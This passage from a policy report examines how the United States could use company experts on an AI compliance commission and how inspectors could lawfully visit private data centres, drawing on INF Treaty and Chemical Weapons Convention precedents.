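| Private adviser on the delegation | Advises officials, who do the talking | Delegation papers, with a clearance | Must disclose interests; needs an exemption to speak for the government | Learns the government's strategy and perhaps rivals' data |
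| Witness for one item | Answers factual questions about the employer | The question and the records it concerns | Few, since everyone knows whom the witness works for | May reveal too much in answer to a follow-up |
| Consultant outside the room | None | Papers that officials select | Whatever the contract says | Sees only what officials pass on |

Federal law lets an agency hire a *special government employee* for up to 130 days in any 365. The State Department usually hires the head of its delegation to the World Radiocommunication Conference this way, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Ambassador Steve Lang on WRC-27 and International Telecom Diplomacy*. Governments hold this conference every three or four years to revise the treaty on radio frequencies. An AI expert hired as a special government employee could sit beside the American commissioner and answer questions on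 the government's behalf.

But a federal employee commits a crime by taking part in a government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The law also covers the financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer, and anyone with whom the employee is discussing a job. Small holdings in investment funds are exempt, but an engineer's millions of dollars in a developer's shares are not. Officials can waive the rule, although letting an OpenAI engineer judge an OpenAI training run would defeat the rule's purpose.

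This role therefore suits a university scientist, or someone who has left a developer and sold their shares in it. Such people may be hard to recruit. The Technology Policy Institute's *Preparing for WRC-27 Panel Recap* describes finding qualified people willing to take a temporary government post as a recurring challenge even for the radio conference, and AI developers pay much better than the State Department.

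A company engineer who appears as a witness doesn't have to be impartial, because the engineer attends for one item, explains what the employer did, and leaves before the delegates discuss whether to believe it. The main danger is an unplanned question. If a Chinese delegate asks why a training run was so inefficient, a proud engineer may also explain how the team fixed the problem, which could be more valuable than anything in the declaration. The U.S. delegation should get the questions in writing beforehand and have the American commissioner decide whether the witness answers each follow-up. U.S. officials should also interview the witness privately before the session. Knowingly lying to them about something important would be a federal crime, which would give them somewhat more reason to rely on the answers.

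Keeping the consultant out of the room protects secrets best. It also fits an old American preference. In its *Policy Governing the Selection of United States Delegations to Multilateral International Conferences* (1976), the Department of Commerce expected companies to make nearly all their contributions before a delegation left the country.

Rutkowski (1980), in *International Forums of Communication*, explains why outside consultants often disappoint. They have to get much of their information from the officials who hired them, who can influence the conclusion by choosing what to hand over. Some are also former colleagues of those officials and think the same way. A consultant who reads only an official's summary of a Chinese answer cannot notice what the official left out.

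### Company staff on telecommunications delegations

The best American precedent for private advisers comes from telecommunications, where companies run the networks that governments negotiate about. Under the 1976 policy, which the State Department wrote and Commerce adopted, every accredited delegate represented the United States rather than an agency or organisation, and had to be indispensable to the work of the meeting.

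Company staff often outnumbered officials on U.S. delegations. The State Department's *Participation of Private-Sector Representatives on U.S. Delegations* (1996) lists four officials and eleven private advisers, including employees of AT&T, MCI, Bell Atlantic and IBM, on the delegation to a standards meeting in Geneva in January 1995. That March, a single official led four company employees to a meeting in Atlanta on tariffs and accounting, two from AT&T and one each from its competitors MCI and Cable and Wireless.

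The State Department publishes such lists because of guidelines it issued in 1979, after it and the Justice Department became concerned about business interests negotiating for the country. Congress was less concerned, and the same year it let the Secretary of State waive the conflict-of-interest laws for private members of the delegation to a ten-week radio conference. Rutkowski saw no justification for treating telecommunications differently from other subjects.

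In 1982 Congress passed a permanent, conditional exemption for telecommunications meetings. A private representative may speak for the United States on a particular matter only if the State Department certifies that no government employee on the delegation is as well qualified and that the choice serves the national interest. The representative must also file a financial disclosure report. An AI commission would need its own exemption, and the same test would suit it well because it requires officials to look for a government expert first.

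Companies on these delegations do not always support the government's position. At the 2023 radio conference, some used overseas affiliates on other countries' delegations to oppose American positions, according to a speaker quoted in Communications Daily's *Next WRC Likely in China Undermining US Positions* (2025). A developer with a Chinese research laboratory could similarly have the laboratory's staff advise Beijing. The conditions for a seat should therefore cover the whole corporate group.

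Governments can also misuse their power to choose delegates. In 2005 the Bush administration removed at least four people from a delegation to a meeting in Guatemala, including employees of Nokia and Qualcomm, because they had given money to John Kerry's presidential campaign. RCR Wireless News' *Nokia, Qualcomm kicked off U.S. delegation on telecom* (2005) reports that a White House spokesman defended the decision. A developer in a public dispute with an administration, as Anthropic was in February 2026, could reasonably fear the same treatment. Written criteria and an open invitation to apply, like the one in the State Department's *Formation of the United States Delegation to the World Radiocommunication Conference* (2007), would make it harder for officials to exclude a company for political reasons.

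The next radio conference will be in Shanghai in 2027, and the American delegation will include many private-sector members, according to Via Satellite's *China's Home Field Advantage at WRC-27 Worries US Operators* (2026). A witness told the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that China owns the networks delegates will use to talk to each other and to Washington. An AI engineer in that position would also risk exposing anything on a work laptop. A commission could meet in a neutral city, as the old one did in Geneva, and experts could travel with borrowed computers holding only the session's papers.

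### Cleared advisers on trade talks

Trade negotiators usually consult companies without including them in the negotiations. The Trade Act of 1974 set up advisory committees whose members can hold security clearances and read confidential negotiating documents. The members tell officials how a proposal would affect their industries.

The Act also protects a company's trade secrets from its competitors. Negotiators who receive a trade secret from a company in confidence may share it with designated officials and certain members of Congress, but not with the advisory committees, where the company's competitors may sit. An AI statute should have the same rule.

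Trade committees have been less successful at representing other interests. *Role of the Private Sector in International Commodity Negotiations Needs Revision* (1978), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that almost all private advisers on agricultural commodities came from industry.

Committees of AI developers are useful while governments are drafting an agreement, since each developer can point out where a definition would not work. They are a poor place to discuss one company's compliance, because the other members would be its rivals.

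A standing group of advisers also has to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires balanced membership and generally gives the public access to meetings and papers. The Trade Act relaxes some of these rules for sensitive negotiations. Without a similar exemption, officials could consult experts one at a time. *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, explains that government guidelines did not treat a meeting as an advisory committee if the official wanted individual opinions rather than a consensus.

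### Hughes employees at Votkinsk

The United States has also used company staff to inspect a Soviet missile plant. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which was hard to tell apart from it. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant at Votkinsk, more than 1,000 kilometres inside the Soviet Union, and monitor what left through its gate. Their equipment included CargoScan, which took X-ray images of large cargo.

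According to a history of the inspections published online by the Federation of American Scientists, the government gave Hughes Technical Services a $1.8 million contract in June 1988 to operate and maintain the equipment. Hughes could fill up to 23 of the 30 posts. The site commander, the deputy and the treaty specialists were military officers or civilian officials of the new On-Site Inspection Agency.

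Brigadier General Eugene Daniel had recommended using contractors, partly because he had been told to keep the agency small and partly because the inspectors would have to live at the site. The government awarded Hughes the contract only after the treaty had taken effect, so government staff had to do the work for the first six or seven weeks while Hughes hired and trained people.

At Votkinsk, Hughes employees ran the machines under a government commander. The employees were not there to explain Hughes's own conduct, and they had no commercial use for what they saw because the Soviet plant did not compete with Hughes. If an OpenAI engineer inspected one of Alibaba's data centres, OpenAI would have its own conduct to explain and a commercial use for what the engineer saw. An AI commission could avoid both problems by hiring a firm that makes monitoring equipment but trains no models, and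 it should sign the contract before the agreement takes effect.

### Getting a security clearance

Company experts need a security clearance to read the intelligence behind a question from the United States. A clearance is the government's decision that it can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level, normally Secret or Top Secret for this work. The process depends partly on the expert's role. An agency can sponsor a temporary employee or a member of its own advisory committee as an individual, and that person can read the papers in a government office. If the government hires a company whose staff will handle secrets under the contract, the company must be eligible too.

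For a company, the process has five parts:

1. **Sponsorship.** A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A federal agency, or a contractor that already has one, must sponsor it and show that it needs access to secrets.
2. **Facility clearance.** For most companies, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks ownership, location and record of lawful conduct. The senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats all need personal clearances. Storing secret papers on company premises requires a further approval.
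3. **Personal investigation.** The employee fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, money and foreign contacts. Investigators check it, and other officials decide whether to grant the clearance.
4. **Nondisclosure agreement.** The employee signs a promise, normally on Standard Form 312, to protect classified information for life.
5. **Need to know.** A clearance does not entitle anyone to a particular file. Whoever controls the file must also decide that the person needs it for the job.

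The federal rule on facility clearances, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), also allows a limited clearance for a single, narrow purpose. The sponsoring agency must explain its compelling need and formally accept the risk. A limited clearance could suit a developer whose help officials need on one question.

The process is slow. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported DCSA's latest averages for company employees, which officials presented at a meeting that ExecutiveGov dates to 2 September 2026:

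| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

If the Chinese delegation raised a question on 1 March and an engineer applied for a Top Secret clearance that day, an average case would finish on 30 October. The US delegation therefore needs a pool of experts who already have clearances.

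The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives lower official figures, at about 60 days for a Top Secret investigation and 40 for Secret, but these cover only the investigation stage and the fastest 90 per cent of cases. The same report shows pending investigations rising from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. It also estimates that about 80 per cent of people going through government vetting can start work on a preliminary decision. An expert might get early access to less sensitive papers in the same way.

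DCSA publishes no timetable for facility clearances. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide for contractors, that as of December 2025 the agency was returning 67 per cent of applications as incomplete. Developers that already do classified work for the government can skip this stage, which gives them an advantage over smaller companies whose experts may be just as good.

### Foreign owners and foreign engineers

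A company is not eligible for a facility clearance if officials think its foreign owners have too much influence over it. A foreign investor with a small stake and no say in management is usually acceptable. If foreign investors have more power, the company may have to agree to arrangements such as putting American citizens with clearances in charge of its classified work. The company must also be organised under American law and located in the United States, so Google DeepMind's British company, for example, could not hold a facility clearance.

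A harder problem for AI developers is that many of their engineers are not American citizens. Under DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, a non-citizen cannot get a clearance but may receive a *limited access authorization*. This authorization goes no higher than Secret, covers one programme or project, and ends when the project does. The industrial security rules also limit its holder to information that officials have approved for release to the holder's country. A Canadian engineer could therefore see some useful papers, while a Chinese citizen would see almost nothing.

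Excessive secrecy would make this worse. Rutkowski complains that the government classified in full several thousand pages of papers for the 1979 radio conference, including positions it had already made public, to avoid marking each paragraph. If an AI delegation did the same, it would keep foreign engineers from reading papers that contained no secrets.

The engineer does not need a clearance to explain their employer's work, because a developer's logs are not normally classified. A Chinese citizen at an American developer could tell American officials why a run failed in April without learning what prompted the question. Export rules might still apply, and the engineer could face pressure from Beijing, so it would be wiser for a colleague to repeat the explanation to the Chinese delegation.

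### Reading secrets and revealing them

A clearance lets an engineer receive American secrets, but an official with authority over foreign disclosure must separately approve sharing them with a Chinese delegate, even when both are in the same meeting. The approval can cover either a particular document or a defined category of facts.

Sharing unclassified information may also require the developer's consent or an export licence. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance could therefore still have no right to tell the Chinese delegation how many chips their employer used.

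Company experts are most likely to err by unintentionally hinting at classified information. Suppose American satellites have detected cooling equipment running all summer at a supposedly idle Chinese data centre. An engineer who knows this might ask, "What were you cooling in August?" The question would reveal to the Chinese delegation what the satellites can detect, even though it quotes no classified document. In the old commission, an intelligence officer vetted American questions to prevent such hints.

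An AI delegation could give each expert a short list of facts they may state and leave everything else to the commissioner. It could also divide the work between two engineers. One would read the intelligence and help officials draft questions. The other would explain the developer's run without having seen the intelligence, and so could not reveal its sources.

### What each expert must keep secret

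The lifelong agreement requires AI researchers, who often write papers and give interviews, to submit anything that might contain classified information for government review before publishing it. If they break the agreement, the government can claim the profits. Under a Department of Defense (2020) rule, company employees with clearances also have reporting duties, which can cover foreign travel and contacts. Temporary State Department employees must also follow the department's review procedures, because its manual includes special government employees among the staff it covers.

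The agreement covers only classified information, and the size of a Chinese company's training run is not automatically classified in the United States. Officials could classify it, because the executive order on classification makes information that a foreign government supplies in confidence eligible, and presumes that leaking it would damage national security. An engineer who passed the figure to colleagues could then be prosecuted. But engineers would need a clearance to see the figure, so most foreign colleagues would be unable to help.

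For less sensitive data, a separate personal undertaking is more convenient. It should name the items the expert saw, forbid using them at work, and remain in force if the expert changes employer. It should have an end date, perhaps five years for the size of a training run, because a vague promise to forget everything would be unfair and hard to enforce. Like the company's duty of secrecy, it must leave the expert free to report a suspected violation to the proper authorities.

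### Keeping rivals apart

Competitors on the same delegation may want conflicting things. For the 2027 radio conference, mobile carriers want the United States to support licensed mobile use of one band, while the cable industry wants it to take no position, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Should Plan Early for WRC, Witnesses Say*. On an AI commission, an American developer might welcome a long investigation that delays a rival's training run.

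Delegation papers are also valuable to a competitor. Rutkowski describes position papers that set out the government's opening position, its fallbacks and its bottom line. A developer that saw such a paper about a rival could learn how far Washington would go to defend that rival.

Separate sessions solve much of this. Officials can hold the first meeting on a question without any companies, as they usually did for telecommunications, then interview each company alone. Each company's expert should leave before the delegation discusses another developer. If officials want a second opinion on a technical explanation, they can remove the company's name and ask a scientist who works for neither company.

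When a company's lawyer asks to see a rival's secrets, American courts consider whether the lawyer takes part in competitive decisions, such as those about prices or product design. The same test would be useful for choosing company experts. An engineer who plans the next training run would fail it, while a safety researcher or an auditor might pass. But such engineers are often the best people to judge whether someone else's explanation makes sense.

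If the delegation cannot do without a company expert, a restriction used in patent cases could help. Courts sometimes bar lawyers who have seen an opponent's technical secrets from working on new patents in the same field for a year or two. An AI expert who had seen a Chinese developer's training methods could likewise stay away from model training and product planning for, say, six months, and do safety testing in the meantime.

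Six months is a long time to lose a leading engineer, so developers would probably offer less important staff unless the government paid them well. A contract might not be enough to enforce the bar, because California, where many developers are based, generally invalidates agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. A federal statute could override California's law.

Antitrust law is another reason to separate companies. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging plans can be evidence of such an agreement. If three developers discussed their release dates while waiting for a session in Geneva, their role as government advisers would give them little protection. A private agreement among them to train smaller models would be riskier still, even if it improved safety.

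Opinions differ on how much a government delegation protects its members from antitrust liability. CircleID, an internet policy site, says that the State Department's leadership of telecommunications delegations shielded private participants. Rutkowski, however, lists antitrust among the reasons officials kept companies out of their first meetings. This protection is probably fairly strong when an expert answers an official's question, and weak when companies make side agreements. An official should chair every joint discussion, follow a written agenda and keep a record.

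Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may help if the government wants developers to coordinate. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for carrying out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved for national defence. The Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Unlike the Act's information power, section 708 does not expire. The defence would not cover experts sharing release dates in casual conversation.

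### Would developers capture the delegation?

Critics of company experts fear that developers would run the American side, and the fear is plausible. A delegation relies on whoever understands the evidence, and developers can afford to send people to every meeting. Rutkowski thought the telecommunications system let those with money and time turn American policy towards "a few narrow self-serving aims". Because officials worked by consensus, a single important participant could sometimes block a position.

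Developers would have a stake in a compliance commission's findings. They might describe their own violations as technical misunderstandings and Chinese violations as deliberate. They could also persuade officials that a check was impossible when it was only expensive. A delegation like the one in Atlanta, with one official and four company employees, would have trouble noticing either problem.

Defenders of seating company experts usually argue that governments don't know enough to manage alone. Koh (2026), in *Written Testimony of Grace Koh*, told the Senate that government and industry experts have traditionally worked together to develop American positions for the radio conference. Scott Harris, a former official of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in 2005 that company members' expertise made them good at persuading other countries. The knowledge gap between governments and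 companies is probably wider in AI. Few officials have managed a training run on 100,000 chips, and what they know may be out of date within a year.

Each argument is right about a different kind of question. Rutkowski concedes that most purely engineering problems have a single correct answer, so it matters less who supplies it. The number of operations a training run used is one such problem, and an expert's answer can be checked against logs and bills. Whether two stages of training should count as one run, however, is a policy choice, and the answer could save a developer a great deal of money. Company experts should supply facts for both questions, but officials should make the policy choice without them present.

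Officials can do this only if they have some technical staff of their own. Government scientists, such as those at the Commerce Department's AI testing office or the national laboratories, can hold clearances permanently and have no product to sell. They may lack recent experience with the largest training runs, so they would still need to question company engineers. University scientists can add a more independent view, but some have research money or shares from developers and should have to disclose them.

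Limiting the number of company experts would also help. According to the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the State Department's telecommunications advisory committee normally has one member per company, and the department can reject its advice. The FCC (2025) asked each organisation to nominate one main representative to the advisory committee for the 2027 radio conference and encouraged each to propose an alternate. An AI delegation could go further and require officials to outnumber company staff at every session.

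Seats for independent experts achieve little unless the government pays for their time. In 1977 Congress let the State Department pay for public interest groups to take part in its work, including on delegations. Rutkowski knew of only four people who had joined a communications delegation this way, all at the 1979 radio conference. Only one stayed for the full ten weeks, and none was happy with their role.

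## Inspecting a private site

Declarations, logs and hashes all come from the party whose compliance is being checked, so the other delegation may eventually want to send inspectors to count the chips. If a company owns the building, the US government needs the company's consent or, in most cases, a judge's warrant before it can let the inspectors in.

### When a commission needs more than documents

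Most questions should be settled without a visit. If a coded record contains a typing error, a corrected figure and a cloud bill will usually be enough. A visit is worthwhile when the doubt is about something physical that can't be checked with hashes or enclaves, such as whether a declared data centre holds the chips its owner reported, or whether an undeclared building holds any.

Baker and colleagues suggest copying a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare buildings at nuclear sites with their plans. The same check could reveal a hidden room containing an undeclared cluster. Inspectors could also leave tamper-evident cameras behind and examine them on the next visit.

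*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes ordinary physical inspections as "currently deployable", though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also describes a stricter standard, meant to catch active deception, that adds short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring. The researchers who devised that standard think it is not yet feasible.

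Companies can also stop an inspection system before it starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how American drug companies, worried about trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against a plan to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention still has no inspectors. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest AI clusters and designing the visits to protect trade secrets.

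### Soviet inspectors at the Hercules plant

The closest American precedent is a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, owned by the Hercules company. The plant made motors for the Pershing II missile from 1982 until 1987, when the INF Treaty banned it. The treaty let American inspectors watch the Soviet plant at Votkinsk and gave the Soviets equivalent rights at Magna. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, Magna was the only American defence plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously.

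Hercules was still making other rocket motors there, and 400 to 500 trucks and other vehicles went in and out each week. Before the Soviets arrived, the company and the On-Site Inspection Agency had a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, built around the 185-acre site. The government also built a single exit road, and any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage had to use it.

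The inspectors could watch every vehicle that left, but they could inspect only those with cargo larger than a set size, based on the Pershing II's first-stage motor. They could stop, measure and weigh these vehicles. They could also patrol the fence at any time for up to 13 years. But "the plant itself could not be entered", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Soviets therefore did not need to watch Hercules make the permitted motors to check that no banned ones came out.

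All employees and senior managers at the plant received training on the treaty and security. The Soviet delegation received site diagrams and photographs of the vehicles it would see. Shortly before the inspectors arrived, the agency's director, General Roland Lajoie, praised Hercules for its "cooperation" after a difficult start. He told reporters that American escorts would always accompany the inspectors, "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more" (Federation of American Scientists).

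Colonel Anatoly Samarin and 21 other Soviet inspectors reached Utah on 2 July 1988 and began work at a private factory there on 5 July. Samarin met the American site commander every day for the first few weeks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Some questions took more than a year to resolve. Diplomats on the treaty's compliance commission, the Special Verification Commission, met in Geneva and negotiated many of the details, including the number of exits and how to measure missile stages. The two governments signed the resulting rules in December 1989.

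Spying was a real concern. In January 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* reported a Soviet defector's claim that Soviet officials once toured American aircraft plants with adhesive on the soles of their shoes, to pick up metal filings that would reveal the alloys. It also reported an American official's suspicion that the Soviets had repaved roads and brushed the ground at a chemical depot to stop visitors from taking samples. Keeping the inspectors outside the Hercules buildings removed most of this risk.

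Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up similar monitoring at the gates of AI data centres in less than two years, using the fences and cameras that many sites already have. The other government would mostly worry about undeclared chips arriving, whereas the worry at Magna was a missile leaving.

A size rule would also be less reliable for chips than for missile stages, which are too big to fit in a car. A car could carry 16 H100 chips, the threshold in the draft superintelligence treaty. The rule would work better for a cluster of 100,000 chips, which would need about 12,500 eight-chip servers and many lorries to deliver them. Even then, inspectors at the gate would learn only how many chips were inside. They would not see a trained model leave, because it is a file that can be sent by cable.

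### What the Fourth Amendment requires

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes, and a treaty cannot override it. Officials normally need a warrant to search without the owner's consent. A judge grants one only if there is *probable cause*, meaning a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime.

Routine inspections raise a legal problem because nobody suspects the owner of wrongdoing. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, considered two ways around this. One was to inspect without a warrant, which the Supreme Court allows in a few heavily regulated industries. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), it approved surprise safety inspections of mines under a law that required at least four inspections of underground mines a year. *New York v. Burger*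 (1987) added that such inspections must serve a substantial government interest, be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and be certain and regular.

Data centres would probably not qualify as a closely regulated industry, the kind that can be inspected without a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Edward Tanzman, a legal scholar, had suggested that American officials could create the history of regular inspection that this exception requires by inspecting chemical plants themselves before any foreign inspectors came. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this would take thousands of visits and infuriate the industry. The idea would be cheaper to try with very large AI data centres because there are far fewer of them, but after *Patel* it would be a risky basis for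 a treaty.

An *administrative warrant* is the safer option. The Supreme Court described it in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), which struck down warrantless workplace safety inspections. Officials must show a judge that they chose the site under a neutral plan, but they do not have to suspect a violation. If their real purpose is to find evidence of a suspected violation, they need a criminal warrant.

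The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) argued that chemical inspections could satisfy these rules. Some critics were less sure about routine visits, because the choice of plant depended partly on how easily someone could misuse it. An AI agreement could avoid that objection by choosing sites at random from all those above a published size.

### From notice to warrant under the 1998 Act

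The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act requires chemical plants to report data to the government and also governs inspections of them. It sets different rules for routine inspections than for *challenge inspections*, which another government demands because it suspects a violation. The table compares a routine inspection of a plant that makes Schedule 3 chemicals with a challenge inspection.

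| Step | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the site | The OPCW, by weighted random selection | The government that suspects a violation |
| Notice to Washington | At least 120 hours before inspectors reach the plant | At least 12 hours before they reach the country |
| Time for the company to answer | Four hours | Four hours |
| If the company refuses | Administrative warrant | Criminal warrant, based on probable cause |
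| Normal time limit | 24 hours | 84 hours |

For a routine visit, the national authority must send written notice to the site's owner and operator within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible after that. The notice names the inspectors and explains why the OPCW chose the site. For a challenge inspection, officials choose when to tell the company, and the notice must include the accusing government's evidence or reasons.

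**Consent.** The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets a site's owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, consent covers any area, item, interview or record the inspectors need for their task, except technology under military export controls. The leader of the American escort team decides whether a request is reasonable.

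If the company refuses a routine visit, officials ask a judge for an administrative warrant. They give the judge a sworn statement specifying what the inspectors will search and affirming that the plant has a duty to report and that the OPCW chose it properly. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly. The company normally has no part in the hearing.

A challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant, for which the government must show probable cause and describe exactly what it will search or seize. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Challenge inspections* (2011), Commerce officials help the Justice Department apply for the warrant. The Act requires a criminal warrant even at a declared plant, where the Justice Department thought in 1996 that an administrative warrant would be enough. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*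 attributes the criminal-warrant rule to compromise language from Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms.

Unless the treaty requires it, inspectors may not examine data on finances, prices, staff, research, patents, or sales other than shipments. They also may not check vehicles entering the site. No sample may go to a laboratory outside the United States.

**Escorts.** An FBI agent must accompany every visit, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Staff from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join, which reassures companies that a treaty visit will not become a general search for violations. That reassurance is only partial because of the Act's rule on sharing data with other agencies. The President can reject an inspector, and no court can review that decision (U.S. Code).

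To get an administrative warrant for most chemical plants, officials must show that the site has had at most one routine inspection so far that year. For the less dangerous chemicals, the visit must not take that year's national total above 20. These limits are conditions for a warrant, so a company could still agree to another visit.

A **facility agreement** between the US government and the OPCW sets out in advance which areas, computers, records and samples at a site are open to inspectors and which are closed. The owner can ask to help prepare for the negotiations and, as far as practicable, observe them. The U.S. Congress's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation* (1998) makes these agreements standard for Schedule 2 plants and available on request for Schedule 3 plants. The owner can still refuse any particular visit, but is probably less likely to do so once the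 limits are written down.

**Presidential refusal.** The President may turn down any inspection that he determines may threaten national security.

Refusing consent is lawful, but obstructing an inspection that the Act authorises can bring a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day. Anyone who knowingly obstructs one also risks a fine and up to a year in prison. The Act also forbids agencies to make a company waive its constitutional rights in return for a federal contract, so the government could not avoid the warrant rules by making consent a condition of its contracts with defence suppliers such as Hercules.

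### Do the exceptions weaken verification?

In 1984 the United States proposed challenge inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. Amy Smithson, a specialist on chemical weapons, therefore thought Congress was undoing America's own achievement. In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in early 1998, she argued that the president's power to refuse inspections "directly contradicts" the treaty, and that other countries would use the same excuse to keep inspectors out. She also objected to the ban on sending samples abroad, since analysis at a foreign laboratory might be the only way to settle a dispute.

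The warrant rule drew criticism too. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that an accusing government might have to reveal secret intelligence to establish probable cause, and that the delay could defeat the purpose of a short-notice visit. In *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, Hersey and Ventura (1998) thought such inspections were impractical because the Justice Department would usually fail to get a warrant. Like Smithson, who wanted to protect the treaty from Congress, they expected the inspections to be weak, but their concern was that the treaty threatened the Fourth Amendment. A decade earlier, Koplow had concluded in *Arms Control Inspection* that some possible inspections would be unlawful in the United States.

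The Justice Department replied that most owners would consent, and that the treaty already allowed for the few who might not. The treaty lets a government take account of "any constitutional obligations" about searches when giving access for a challenge inspection. If a judge refused a warrant, the United States would therefore still be complying with the treaty, but it would have to make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

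This reply is convincing about warrants but does little to defend the presidential refusal. The Constitution does not require a President to turn inspectors away because a site is sensitive. The treaty lets governments protect sensitive installations during a visit, for instance by covering equipment, but it requires them to permit the inspection. Defenders can fairly say that a President needs some way to protect a laboratory doing secret military work, but a narrower rule could have done that.

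Challenge inspections were still untested when Smithson returned to the subject in *Still Rudderless* in 1999, and no government is known to have requested one since, so experience has not settled the argument. She did find that escorts could obstruct inspectors even without a formal exception. At an early inspection in the United States, the inspectors brought the wrong electrical adapter. Their hosts would not lend them the right one or let them buy it nearby, because it was not approved equipment.

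For an AI agreement, probable cause would be the harder problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that intelligence agencies know where the large data centres are, so challenge inspections would more often concern smaller or hidden sites, about which there is less evidence. Beijing would have to give American officials enough intelligence to persuade an American judge. The judge would also need evidence of a crime, so Congress would have to criminalise hiding a cluster.

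A broader plan for routine inspections could avoid some of this. Suppose inspectors could visit any building with a power supply above 50 megawatts, declared or not, and chose ten at random each year from a list of 40. They would not have to accuse the owner of anything, so an administrative warrant should be available. Each building would have a 25 per cent chance of a visit in any year and about a 58 per cent chance of at least one in three years. The plan would miss small clusters but cover one with 100,000 H100s, which needs well over 100 megawatts.

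The two governments should also limit the right to refuse access on national security grounds, because China would surely want it too and has no independent court to restrain its use. They could, for example, allow refusals only for rooms that each side had listed beforehand as military, though a long list would be a warning sign. They could also require the refusing side to offer other evidence within ten days.

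### A data centre with several tenants

A chemical plant usually has one company in charge, but a data centre may have a landlord, several tenants and thousands of customers. Suppose a landlord owns a building with three halls. A developer has 100,000 AI chips in Hall A, a cloud company has 20,000 in Hall B that it rents to customers, and a bank keeps ordinary servers in Hall C. The agreement limits each training run to 10²⁷ operations, and the building is due for a routine inspection. These details and the arrangements in the table are illustrative.

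| Part of the site | Who consents | What inspectors may do | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, loading dock, power rooms | Landlord | Compare deliveries and power use with the declared chips | Electricity prices, staff records |
| Hall A | Developer | Count and test a sample of servers; read the job log | Weights, training code, network settings |
| Hall B | Cloud company | Count and test a sample of servers | Customers' names, files and messages |
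| Hall C | Bank | Look into the racks to confirm there are no AI chips | Everything stored on the machines |

**Who consents.** The 1998 Act accepts consent from the owner, operator, occupant "or" agent in charge, but a court would probably not let a landlord consent on a tenant's behalf. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a landlord could not consent to a search of a tenant's house, and a locked hall that a company rents is a fairly close parallel. An AI statute should require consent from whoever controls each area. If the developer refused, officials would seek a warrant for Hall A while the inspectors started elsewhere.

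Four hours is a short time to reach four companies, particularly at night, so each tenant should name someone in advance who has authority to decide. The landlord could also ask tenants to agree to inspections in their leases. But if a statute required them to agree, a court might not regard their consent as voluntary.

Congress could not copy the 1998 Act's exclusions from inspection unchanged. A developer could withhold its training logs by calling them "research data", and inspectors would miss new chip deliveries because they could not check vehicles entering the site. The AI statute should name the few logs that inspectors may open, and a facility agreement should apply that list to each hall. The agreement should also list the inspectors' equipment, including the adapters.

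Inspectors would count servers and switch on a random sample, since dummy machines can carry convincing serial numbers. They should also check whether a fast cable joins one data hall to another, because the two halls could then work as one cluster. The developer could cover its other network equipment, as the Office of Technology Assessment advised chemical companies to do with sensitive machinery.

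Counting the chips makes some logs unnecessary. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the 20,000 chips in Hall B could do at most about 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, even running nonstop. That is below the limit, so if no fast cable joins them to other chips, the inspectors have little reason to ask what any customer did.

Hall A could reach the limit in about four months at full speed, so the inspectors need to check its job log. Suppose the developer has declared one run of 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 174 days at 40 per cent of full speed. The inspectors would use the log to check what the chips did for the rest of the year. It could identify each job by a code and give its dates and number of chips, but not its purpose. A job that used 8,000 chips for three days could have done at most 2 × 10²⁴ operations, so the inspectors could skip it unless many such jobs seemed to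 belong to the same model.

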